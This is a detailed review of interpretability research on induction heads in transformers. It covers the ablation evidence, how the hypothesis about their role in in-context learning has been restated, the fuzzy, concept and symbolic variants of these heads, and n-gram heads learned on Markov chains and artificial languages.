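Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations by far their strongest evidence. They removed one head at a time:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the heads to keep their saved patterns.
3. Measure how much Δ changes.

A previous-token head helps with induction by determining where a later head attends. Because step 2 keeps the saved attention patterns in place, removing a previous-token head leaves the induction circuit largely working. The effect measured for induction heads therefore includes the previous-token heads' contribution. The paper's appendix also has results for full ablations, which let the attention patterns change.

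In the small models without feed-forward layers, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of Δ from the start of the phase change to the end of training. This result is easier to trust because, apart from a rescaling, these models' output is a sum of one term from each head and a term that depends only on the current token, so in-context learning has to come from the heads. Olsson and colleagues also argued by elimination that induction heads were responsible, since the only other candidates in a two-layer model are basic copying heads, which one-layer models also have without much of a fall in loss.

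Removing most of the other heads increased Δ. The researchers admitted that this seemed "kind of crazy" at first, but it can happen because Δ is the difference between two losses. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.5 nats, and the loss at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.8. Δ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context. When the damage removes that knowledge, the context can still make up for the loss, and more often late in a text. So a model with a higher Δ isn't necessarily better at using context. This doesn't undermine the result for induction heads, because removing them lowers Δ.

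Feed-forward layers make the ablations harder to interpret, and for models with these layers, Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that induction heads do most in-context learning only suggestive. Removing a head can disrupt a later feed-forward layer by shifting its inputs, which makes the head look more important than it is. A feed-forward layer may also draw on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so both look unimportant.

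*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which the effects of many induction heads added up. When researchers removed the strongest head, weaker ones could replace it with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing heads one at a time may therefore understate their combined effect.

The 2022 paper also lists some unexplained exceptions. In a six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on Δ from removing the others. In a six-layer model without feed-forward layers, removing one head that wasn't an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the phase change.

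*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a more recent example of the difficulty with feed-forward layers. It measured how well small open models could still copy synthetic text after their top induction head was removed. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, removing the head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. A feed-forward block is a much larger part of a model than one head, so this is weak evidence that the block does any copying. But if a model depends on both parts even for literal copying, it is hard to say which of them accounts for most of the model's performance.

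Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models. The compute needed for ablations grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads and each removal takes longer to test. Other researchers later removed induction heads from larger models.

### From small models to large ones

The paper rates its own evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning, and that they contribute the *majority* of it.

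| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The hypothesis corresponds to the bottom right cell, the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning in large models. Each cell gives the rating of its strongest single argument, and the paper also rates the arguments separately. The "medium" in this cell comes entirely from the timing of the phase change. The smeared keys count as weak evidence, the ablations don't apply, and the other arguments offer plausibility or analogy at best.

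Timing is also harder to establish in the large models, which had 14 or 15 saved versions, each at about twice as many training steps as the one before. The small models had 200, saved at regular intervals. For the four smallest of the large models, the relevant versions fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion. The researchers acknowledged that a coincidence is less surprising when there are so few points to compare.

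"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives further support for extending the claim from small models to large ones. Some heads in the largest model studied meet the definition of an induction head and also help with translation or match lines of text by category. The paper also compares an induction head to a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome. Such a method improves as earlier cases accumulate, so induction heads should lower the loss later in a text in a model of any size. This is a good argument that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it doesn't show how much of it they account for.

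The third argument was from continuity. Small and large models all go through a phase change, gain about the same amount of Δ and form induction heads. The researchers reasoned that if the mechanism changed somewhere between two layers and forty, their measurements would probably show it, but they saw no sign of a change.

The larger models showed some signs of change, although none shows that the mechanism behind Δ is different. Induction heads form in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but most are in the first half of the layers in the 24-layer and 40-layer models. The full-scale models above 16 layers also have a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads find the token that followed last time and make it less likely. Olsson and colleagues listed them as a curiosity, but these heads are at least evidence that large models use prefix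 matching for something other than copying.

The rival explanation Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that other "composition heads" also form during the phase change. Like induction heads, these build on the output of heads in earlier layers. A small model has few heads, so it may form only the most useful kind, but a large model has room for many kinds, and above some size the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads. This would produce the same jump in Δ at the same time, and the experiments on small models can't rule it out.

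Some evidence suggests that such heads exist. In a discussion under the post *some common confusion about induction heads*, its author, who had worked at Redwood Research, describes a test on the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers replaced the distant context that a single head received with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but scored low on the test for induction heads, which uses random tokens. The author didn't know what these heads were doing. They may do something like induction, but only on natural text.

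Evidence from other research was mixed. Olsson and colleagues cite experiments by O'Connor and Andreas in which keeping the words of the context in order was important, as one would expect if models match sequences. But in some of them, deleting every word except the nouns improved the loss, which seems inconsistent with the hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues replied that the improvements were small and appeared only after retraining the models on the altered text.

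### Why the score barely changes with model size

After the phase change, Δ is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters. It is also about the same soon after the phase change as at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues found this one of the strangest results in the paper. When they compared various earlier tokens with the last one in a context of 8,192 tokens, the models still differed only slightly, and for some choices of earlier token the small models did slightly better.

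Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount.

Suppose that a small model's loss falls from 4.0 nats at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and that a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both have a Δ of 0.4. The small model's typical probability for the next token rises from 1.8% to 2.7%, and the large model's from 8.2% to 12.2%. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the large model's 0.4 is probably harder to achieve, since it has already picked up everything easy. On this view, Δ stays constant because the models' growing ability and the growing difficulty cancel out, though they called the exactness of the balance a mystery. They also raised the possibility that what a model can learn from the context overlaps little with what it can learn in other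 ways, so these gains don't get harder.

Large models seem to extract a lot of information from the first few tokens, perhaps partly because they already know more about the world. Some of this is in-context learning in the ordinary sense, because earlier text helps predict later text, but Δ doesn't measure anything that happens before token 50. The capitals prompt, "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", is only about ten tokens long, so a model could learn to complete prompts like that without any direct effect on Δ.

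Model size also affects few-shot performance much more than it affects Δ. Brown and colleagues found that abilities such as arithmetic can change abruptly as models grow. But Δ stays about the same across a thousandfold range of sizes in the full-scale models, so it can't be measuring the ability that sets GPT-3 apart from a tiny model.

The constant score is a problem for the argument from continuity. The same mechanism may produce it in every model. That fits the induction-head hypothesis well, but it would also mean that Δ measures only the context use that a two-layer model is capable of, and misses what larger models add. Alternatively, larger models may reach the same score by different means, in which case the results from small models don't carry over. Either way, the evidence doesn't establish that induction heads account for most of large models' use of context. Researchers have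 since tested more directly what Δ measures, by removing heads from trained models and by training models with little pressure to copy.

### How later papers restate the hypothesis

The 2022 hypothesis was that heads that do *approximate* matching *might* produce most of the fall in *loss*. Later papers often omit one or more of these qualifications.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, says the six arguments in the 2022 paper support the view that induction heads are "a primary mechanism" behind in-context learning. The survey states the rule in its literal form, in which a repeated token A leads the head to predict the same token B that followed A earlier. But Olsson and colleagues presented their arguments as a circumstantial case, and its strength differed greatly between small and large models.

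In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) introduce in-context learning as performing tasks from a few demonstrations. They describe induction heads as finding earlier occurrences of the current token and copying what followed, and write that Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in transformers. Each statement is defensible separately, but together they amount to a claim about literal copying and few-shot tasks, and most of the 2022 evidence concerned neither few-shot accuracy nor large models. In their own experiments, Pouw and colleagues found that a speech model could no longer learn to read sentences aloud from demonstrations after they removed its top induction heads.

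Sometimes a further conclusion depends on the restatement. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) discusses whether chatbots that people treat as friends or partners adapt to their users. It describes induction heads as tracking which token followed which, and treats this as confirming how limited the adaptation is. It concludes that the chatbot shows an "increasingly precise dependence on a growing pile of text" and doesn't really learn. Part of this reasoning holds under any account of the mechanism, because the model's weights don't change during a conversation. The rest assumes literal copying, but a mechanism that matches by meaning could adapt to a person in ways that a record of which token followed which could not.

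The 2022 paper made this reading easy because its abstract defines induction heads by the literal rule of matching and copying, then says they might be the mechanism for most in-context learning. The approximate version of the rule appears only in the introduction.

*some common confusion about induction heads* identifies another cause, which its author calls a drift in the concept. Writers often introduce induction heads as the two-head circuit from small models, then add that "they" may account for most in-context learning. But the second claim is about heads in larger models, which researchers had identified by their behaviour on random tokens without knowing how they worked. The author reports meeting many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models.

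Even more careful summaries can leave out approximate matching. In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues cite the ablations only as evidence about the attention-only model and say that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. But they add that the core principle is still retrieving tokens "based on repeated subsequence matches". In the translation list "chat, maison, livre, pluie; cat, house, book," nothing repeats except the commas, so a head that relied on exact repetition could not find "pluie", let alone turn it into "rain".

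## Matching similar words and copying meanings

To continue the translation list with "rain", a head has to match "book" with "livre", attend to the next French word, "pluie", and favour an English word with the same meaning. The approximate (or "fuzzy") rule in the 2022 hypothesis allows this because neither the match nor the copy has to be exact. But words can be similar in meaning, sound, grammatical role or place in a list, and a rule that allows every kind of similarity might fit anything a head does.

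The looser rule needs no new machinery. A formal account in *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) has an induction head compare tokens by the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. In the notation used so far, it predicts

$$\hat{x}_{i+1} = \sum_{j} \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W x_{j-1}\big)\, x_j$$

The head compares the current token $x_i$ with each earlier token $x_{j-1}$ and copies the next token, $x_j$, in proportion to how closely the two match. Only exact repeats score highly if different words have unrelated vectors, but if "cat" and "chat" have similar vectors, "chat" also counts as a match for "cat".

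Suppose an attention score is ten times the similarity, "chat" has a similarity of 0.8 to the current word "cat", and eight other words each have a similarity of 0.1. The word after "chat" then gets 99% of the attention. If the text also contains an earlier "cat", with a similarity of 1, the word after it gets 88% and the word after "chat" gets 12%. So a single head could copy literally when there is an exact repeat and use the nearest match when there isn't.

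### Three heads from one large model

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the approximate rule with three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. They counted all three as induction heads because of their scores on random tokens:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The researchers gave the model the same sentence about a temple in English, then French, then German. As the model read the later versions, the translation head attended to the earlier words whose meaning should come next. Because the three languages order their words differently, the head's attention had to jump around instead of staying a fixed distance back.

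Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process the translation head's output, which would explain its low copying score. The head may write something like the meaning of "temple" into the residual stream, and other components may then select the German word. The researchers didn't test this, but later experiments on other models support it.

For the pattern-matching head, they wrote lines of two words and a label, such as "June lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2". The label was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. The head has to compare the categories of both words, because the current token is a colon, which appears in every line. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct earlier positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over four equally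 common labels. At "January bird", it mostly attended to the line with "April fish" rather than the one with "grey bird", even though "bird" was an exact repeat.

The pattern-matching head matches loosely but copies the label exactly, while the translation head also copies loosely. Olsson and colleagues called these examples anecdotal. They had found many heads that translate, but they didn't measure how much these heads contribute to the token-loss difference.

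### Copying a related word

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe "semantic induction heads" in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. These heads attend to one word and, instead of copying it, raise the probability of a related word. When such a head attends to "pen", for example, it might raise the probability of "nice", which modifies "pen" in the sentence, or "writing", which is what a pen is for.

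They looked for these heads in InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 384 heads, using 1,000 passages with labelled relations. Three relations were grammatical, such as verb and object. Seven were semantic, such as "part of" and "used for". For each pair of related words, they kept the heads that attended to the first word at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other, and computed a relation index:

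$$a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_{k} q_k}$$

Here $q_k$ is how far the head's output raises the probability of token *k* above the average for the tokens in the text so far, with negative values set to zero. An index of 1 means that the head raises only the related word above that average. The strongest heads scored close to 0.3 for subjects and objects. When the researchers replaced the related word with the tenth token of the text, every head scored below 0.1. Each semantic relation had between 5 and 15 heads.

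The tenth token is a weak baseline. Related words tend to be close together, so a head that favoured any word near the attended one would probably beat it too. The definition also no longer requires prefix matching. The index covers only cases where a head is already attending to the first word, whatever the reason, so a head can qualify without finding an earlier occurrence of any token.

Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and tracked what they called three levels of in-context learning. At the start of training, the loss on later tokens began to fall relative to the loss on earlier ones. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the model started answering few-shot prompts in the right format, giving a number when the examples used numbers. After roughly 4 billion, it started giving the right number. Around then, the relation index of some heads began to rise and the copying scores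 of others began to drop.

The researchers concluded that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning, and suggested that direct copying can lead to wrong answers on harder tasks. Both ideas are plausible, but the only evidence for them is timing, since the researchers didn't remove any heads. Four billion tokens also falls within the period when Olsson and colleagues' models went through the phase change, when many things were changing at once.

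### Copying a whole word

Words often take several tokens, and a word's translation may take a different number. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "potatoes", which takes two tokens in English and four in French. A head that copies one token at a time can't line up the tokens of the two words. The researchers propose that models also have "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

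To find them, they measured each head's effect on a word's second token. With "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the test goes like this:

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything before the repeat with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy.
3. Run the corrupted version, but at the last random token before the final "w", swap in one head's output from the original.
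4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" goes up after "w".

The swap happens one position before "w". A head that raises "ax" from there is probably carrying more than the next token. Averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and terms, the concept copying score of a head *h* is

$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big(P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\big)$$

where $c_2$ is the second token, $P$ is its probability in the corrupted run and $P_h$ its probability after the swap. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word, and measures the probability of the very next token.

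In the four open models the researchers tested, the two scores were unrelated or negatively correlated. As a check, they measured whether heads also raised the probability of the second of several random tokens. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names, so concept heads don't seem to be copying arbitrary strings.

Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head did. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for judging their importance.

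The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different places. When the next word is "waxwing", a token head should attend to its first token, "w". A concept head should attend to its last token, "wing", because models tend to gather a word's meaning there. In Llama-2-7b, token copying scores correlated at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and concept copying scores correlated at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Both correlations are moderate, and attention to word endings accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in concept copying.

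### What remains when one kind of head is gone

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages. They used prompts much like the translation list: ten words, followed by their counterparts in the same order. This is what happened in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
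| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Gets worse |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Removing either set of heads damages a task that removing the other does not, so neither set matters more for every task. A model can still copy English words after either removal, presumably because it can copy them with either set.

After Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads out of 1,024, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase text it was supposed to copy. It kept the meaning of a literary sentence but dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". After the same change, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop more compactly. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. One patient read "canary" as "parrot". The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that was enough to cause paraphrasing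 without stopping copying altogether, so the examples show that paraphrasing can happen but not how often.

The separation is weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with translation. It also varies by model. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers had no good explanation for this, but suggested that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion.

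These experiments are much better evidence for loose copying than for loose matching. The word lists were numbered, so when a model reached item 4 in the second list, it could find the right word by looking for the earlier "4". The concept copying score also relies on an exact repeat of random tokens. A concept head could therefore pass all of these tests by matching exact tokens and copying a meaning.

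To test what the concept heads carry, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to answer with the Chinese for "child". Patching a different set of heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These results fit Olsson and colleagues' guess about their translation head, since a head that carries a meaning needs other components to turn it into words.

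### Matching by correlation, sound or role

Loose matching is easiest to isolate when nothing ever repeats exactly. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy A Minimalist Benchmark for Studying Transformer Induction*, replaced words with random vectors. Each sequence ends with a vector $e$ that is correlated with one earlier vector, at a random position $t_0$, and with none of the others. The model has to output a transformed version of the vector that came next:

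$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon$$

The matrix $C$ determines what counts as similar, $W_V$ transforms the answer $v$, and ξ and ε are noise. A model can't memorize which vectors go together, because every sequence has new ones.

Transformers trained on this task formed the familiar two-head circuit, and the loss fell sharply just as the heads formed. The researchers then froze the attention layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task, which is good evidence that the two-head circuit doesn't depend on exact matches. However, the researchers designed the original task so that a model would need this circuit to solve it. Models can predict natural text in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how language models match similar words.

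A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a "fuzzy poetry induction head" in a language model, which attends from the word "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. In an ordinary induction head, the largest contributions should come from pairs like "the current token is X" and "this token comes after X". In this head, they instead involved a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line. This is a single example, but the method could identify the kind of similarity that any given head uses.

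Even literal copying can involve a choice based on content. If the current token has occurred several times before, a head has to select one occurrence to copy from. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared the choices of certain heads with a search for exact matches of the preceding tokens. In about a tenth of cases, the two differed and the heads were right. In those cases, the occurrence they picked usually shared no preceding tokens with the current position, and it usually wasn't the most recent one.

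Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task where the words themselves have nothing in common. Each prompt had two complete examples and an unfinished one, as in "kite plum kite, oval seven oval, under rain". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "under". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "rain". Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time, and the researchers found evidence for three steps:

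1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" attend from the third word of each example to the earlier copy of the same word. They carry over its place in the example instead of its identity.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each earlier example. They carry over its role, such as "same as the first word".
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

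To test whether heads carry words or roles, the researchers patched head outputs between two prompts that had the same answer under different rules. "Under rain" after ABA examples and "rain under" after ABB examples both continue with "under". If a head carries the word, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role, the patch should push the answer towards "rain", as it did for the symbolic induction heads. Removing the top heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas nearly all of a set of control heads could be removed before that happened.

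The symbolic induction heads differed from ordinary induction heads. Their scores correlated weakly with prefix matching on random tokens (0.13) but strongly with function vector scores (0.82), which measure how much a head helps the model perform a task. Yang and colleagues took this to mean that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. But they computed the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB prompts, which makes a high correlation less surprising. They also found that the outputs of the symbolic induction heads carried some information about the particular words, so the roles weren't perfectly abstract.

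### One mechanism or several

The variants differ in what they match, what they copy and whether they pass the test that defined induction heads in 2022:

| Kind of head | What it matches | What it copies | Random-token test | Test prompts it could complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | The same tokens | The next token | Passes | Random string |
| Translation | A word with the same meaning | Probably the next word's meaning | Passes, but copies weakly | Translation list, with help from later layers |
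| Pattern matching | Words in the same categories | The label | Passes | Random string |
| Semantic | Not specified | A word related to the attended one | Not required | None shown |
| Concept | A repeated token, at least in the tests | The meaning of a whole word | Mostly fails | Translation list |
| Symbolic | A place in a pattern | A role | Scores almost unrelated | None shown |
| Heads trained on correlated vectors | A correlated vector | The next vector, transformed | Passes an equivalent test | Random string, with new input and output layers |

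The first reason to call these one mechanism is that the same heads from 2022 that copied random tokens also translated and matched categories. Olsson and colleagues suggested two possible explanations. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general rule, just as "translating" English into English is repeating it. Or a head may copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which may represent a word and its translation in the same way. Either would be efficient, because a model could learn the circuit once and apply it to whatever its other layers represent. Gonon and colleagues' frozen attention layers worked in roughly this way.

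Concept heads and token heads also show signs of a common origin. During training, some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7b scored highly on token copying before they became concept heads, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. A few heads in each of Feucht and colleagues' models still copy both tokens and concepts. For instance, one of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attends to the ends of words.

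The evidence for several mechanisms comes mostly from ablations. If the same heads performed both kinds of copying, removing them should damage both, but in Llama-2-7b ablation can remove one kind and leave the other. The symbolic heads differ even more, because they pass on a role that other heads must turn into a word before it is useful. They also barely overlap with the heads that pass the random-token test.

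I think the disagreement is partly about what "mechanism" means. The variants other than semantic heads share a form of computation, in which a head finds something that corresponds to the current position and uses what came next. In large models, though, different heads often carry out these variants. A shared form isn't enough to support the 2022 hypothesis, because Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads during training by their prefix matching on random tokens. A concept head or symbolic head that scored low on this measure would hardly have shown up in their results. So even if such heads produce a large part of in-context learning, the timing of the phase change isn't direct evidence that they do.

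### When the definition stops excluding anything

If any query-key product counted as a match and any output counted as a copy, every attention head would be an induction head. The claim that induction heads do most in-context learning would then mean little more than that attention moves information between tokens, which is true of transformers by design.

Published descriptions have moved partly in this direction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes induction heads as attending to the earlier token most similar to the current one. It adds that even in toy models, a head that has seen what followed "the cat" could continue "the dog" in the same way. That is possible in principle, but in the two-layer models Redwood Research tested, exact matches accounted for most of the induction head's value. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning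 of LLMs* (2024) uses the name for heads that attend based on a relation between words and then shift along a syntactic relation, which need not lead to the next token.

The 2022 test is much stricter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed for both matching and copying. The researchers wanted to know whether "opinion heads", which respond when a prompt names a particular answer, were ordinary induction heads. None of the ten opinion heads passed, and all ten had copying scores close to zero. The question would have had no clear answer under a loose enough definition of copying.

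A middle position would drop the random-token requirement but still require an induction head to attend to what came *after* the match. Translation, pattern-matching and concept heads would still count as induction heads under this definition. It would exclude semantic heads, unless they meet the condition for some other reason, because a head that attends to "pen" and favours "writing" doesn't use what followed an earlier match.

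The shift alone still leaves "similar" undefined, which becomes a problem with the capitals prompt, "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Egypt is similar to Greece, and "Cairo" is similar to "Athens", so the approximate rule seems to give the right answer. But "Lima" is similar to "Athens" too. To get "Cairo", a model has to use the difference between the two countries as well:

$$\text{Cairo} \approx \text{Athens} - \text{Greece} + \text{Egypt}$$

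Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this kind of arithmetic on Llama-2-7b's internal vectors. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with the raw vectors, and 80% of the time after they transformed the vectors with the combined output weights of the top 80 concept heads. They searched only the words in the task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

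This shows that concept heads read information that relates countries to capitals in a regular way. It doesn't show that the heads work out the answer, because the researchers did the adding and subtracting themselves. A concept head that copied the meaning of "Athens" would supply only one of the three terms. Counting "Cairo" as an approximate copy of "Athens" credits the head with the other two, and by that standard almost any correct answer could count as a copy of an earlier one. Gonon and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the matrix $C$ in advance, so a head can fail by attending to the wrong vector. To apply the approximate rule to language, researchers would similarly have to decide which likenesses count before looking at what the heads do.

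## N-gram heads: from copying a token to estimating a distribution

Loose matching helps when the current word has no exact match earlier in the text, but a word can also have too many exact matches. In a story about a harbour, "the" might appear thirty times, followed by "boat", "captain", "quay" and many other words. At the next "the", all thirty earlier copies match equally well, so an induction head that matches only one token has no basis for selecting among the words that followed them.

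To address this, a head can match more of the preceding text. It can also use the matches to estimate which tokens are likely to come next, instead of picking one match to copy. Both ideas come from n-gram models, which are among the oldest language models.

### Counting what came next

An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. A bigram model predicts the next token from one preceding token, a trigram model from two, and a unigram model only from how often each token occurs. The simplest estimate of the probability that token *m* follows a context *u* is a ratio of counts:

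$$\hat p(m \mid u) = \frac{N(u,m)}{N(u)}$$

$N(u)$ is the number of times the context $u$ appears, and $N(u,m)$ is the number of those times that $m$ came next. Older language models took these counts from a large body of training text. For in-context learning, the counts come from the prompt.

Suppose 12 of the 30 occurrences of "the" came right before "boat". The bigram estimate for "boat" is then 0.4. Now suppose the story has reached "aboard the", a phrase that has already appeared four times, three of them right before "boat". The trigram estimate is 0.75. The longer context gives a sharper prediction, but it is based on four cases instead of thirty.

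An n-gram head is an attention head that matches several preceding tokens and predicts from what followed the matches. If "aboard the" has appeared four times, three of them followed by "boat", a head that attends equally to the four following tokens gives "boat" three quarters of its attention, which is the trigram estimate. Because attention is a weighted average, a head that copies a token when there is one match will estimate a distribution when there are many. An induction head that matches a single token can also estimate a distribution this way, and *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* calls such heads "statistical induction heads".

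A head's output normally feeds into the logits, so its attention shares don't directly become probabilities. But Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that a simple linear rescaling can bring the predictions close to optimal.

### Single symbols first, then pairs

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Most of their chains had two or three symbols. Each training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so a model couldn't memorize them and had to work them out from the sequence. A nearly optimal way to do this is to count pairs:

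$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times symbol *j* has followed symbol *i*, $N_i$ is the number of times anything has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of symbols. The added 1 gives pairs that haven't appeared yet a nonzero probability.

Two-layer models without feed-forward layers learned this in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon began to predict from how often each symbol had occurred (the unigram solution), and continued to do so for a long time. Then the loss dropped suddenly as they switched to the bigram solution. By the end, their attention patterns matched the basic induction circuit. One-layer models never switched to the bigram solution.

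When the next symbol depended on the last two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram. Models with one head per layer did no better than bigram prediction.

The unigram stage seems to delay the bigram solution more than it helps the model reach it. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which the frequencies of single symbols carried no information. These models reached the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that induction heads might appear abruptly in language models partly because a cruder solution that already lowers the loss may delay them. The researchers left open whether this happens with natural text.

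Using a new chain for every sequence also affects what the model learns. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers on a fixed set of ten-symbol chains and varied the number of chains. Models trained on many chains counted pairs using an induction circuit, while those trained on few learned to recognize which chain a sequence came from and retrieve its probabilities from their weights. Models trained on an intermediate number counted at first and switched to recognition later in training.

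Recognition uses a different circuit. The first layer still collects pairs, but the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence to summarize the chain. Feed-forward layers help turn the summary into a prediction. Recognition needs less text than counting because the model only has to choose among chains it already knows. Both strategies improve predictions as a sequence goes on, so researchers couldn't tell them apart with a measure like the token-loss difference. The result also identifies a circuit for the kind of recognition Xie and colleagues described, at least in a small model.

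### Learning a new language from examples

In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Akyürek and colleagues studied a harder problem, which they call in-context language learning. They generated artificial languages with random finite automata, machines that move among 4 to 12 states and emit a symbol with each move. Each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely. A prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model has to predict each next symbol. The test languages didn't appear in training.

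The same symbol can lead to different states depending on what came before it, so a model often needs more than the last symbol to know what can follow. The researchers compared ten architectures, including LSTMs, newer recurrent models and convolutional ones. Transformers did clearly better than the rest, and most of the others did worse than simple n-gram counting unless they had a lot of training data.

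Every architecture except one succeeded with 5,000 training examples on associative recall, a simpler task that requires retrieving whatever followed a given symbol earlier. The transformers' advantage in learning languages is therefore unlikely to come just from copying after a one-token match.

Akyürek and colleagues then looked at how the transformers did it. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous symbol. Chained together, they gave each position a record of the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5 used this record, so that after "nh", for example, it attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of "nh". It didn't favour copies where the automaton had been in the same state, though one might expect that of a model that had worked out the automaton.

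The researchers also trained probes, small networks that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Probes recovered the relative frequencies of two- and three-symbol sequences more accurately from transformers than from other architectures, but not raw counts. This is roughly what attention should produce, because its weights sum to one, which preserves proportions but not totals.

Finally, they compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of other methods. The measure was total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

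| Compared with | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| N-gram statistics, reweighted by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| Trigram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch, a method that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

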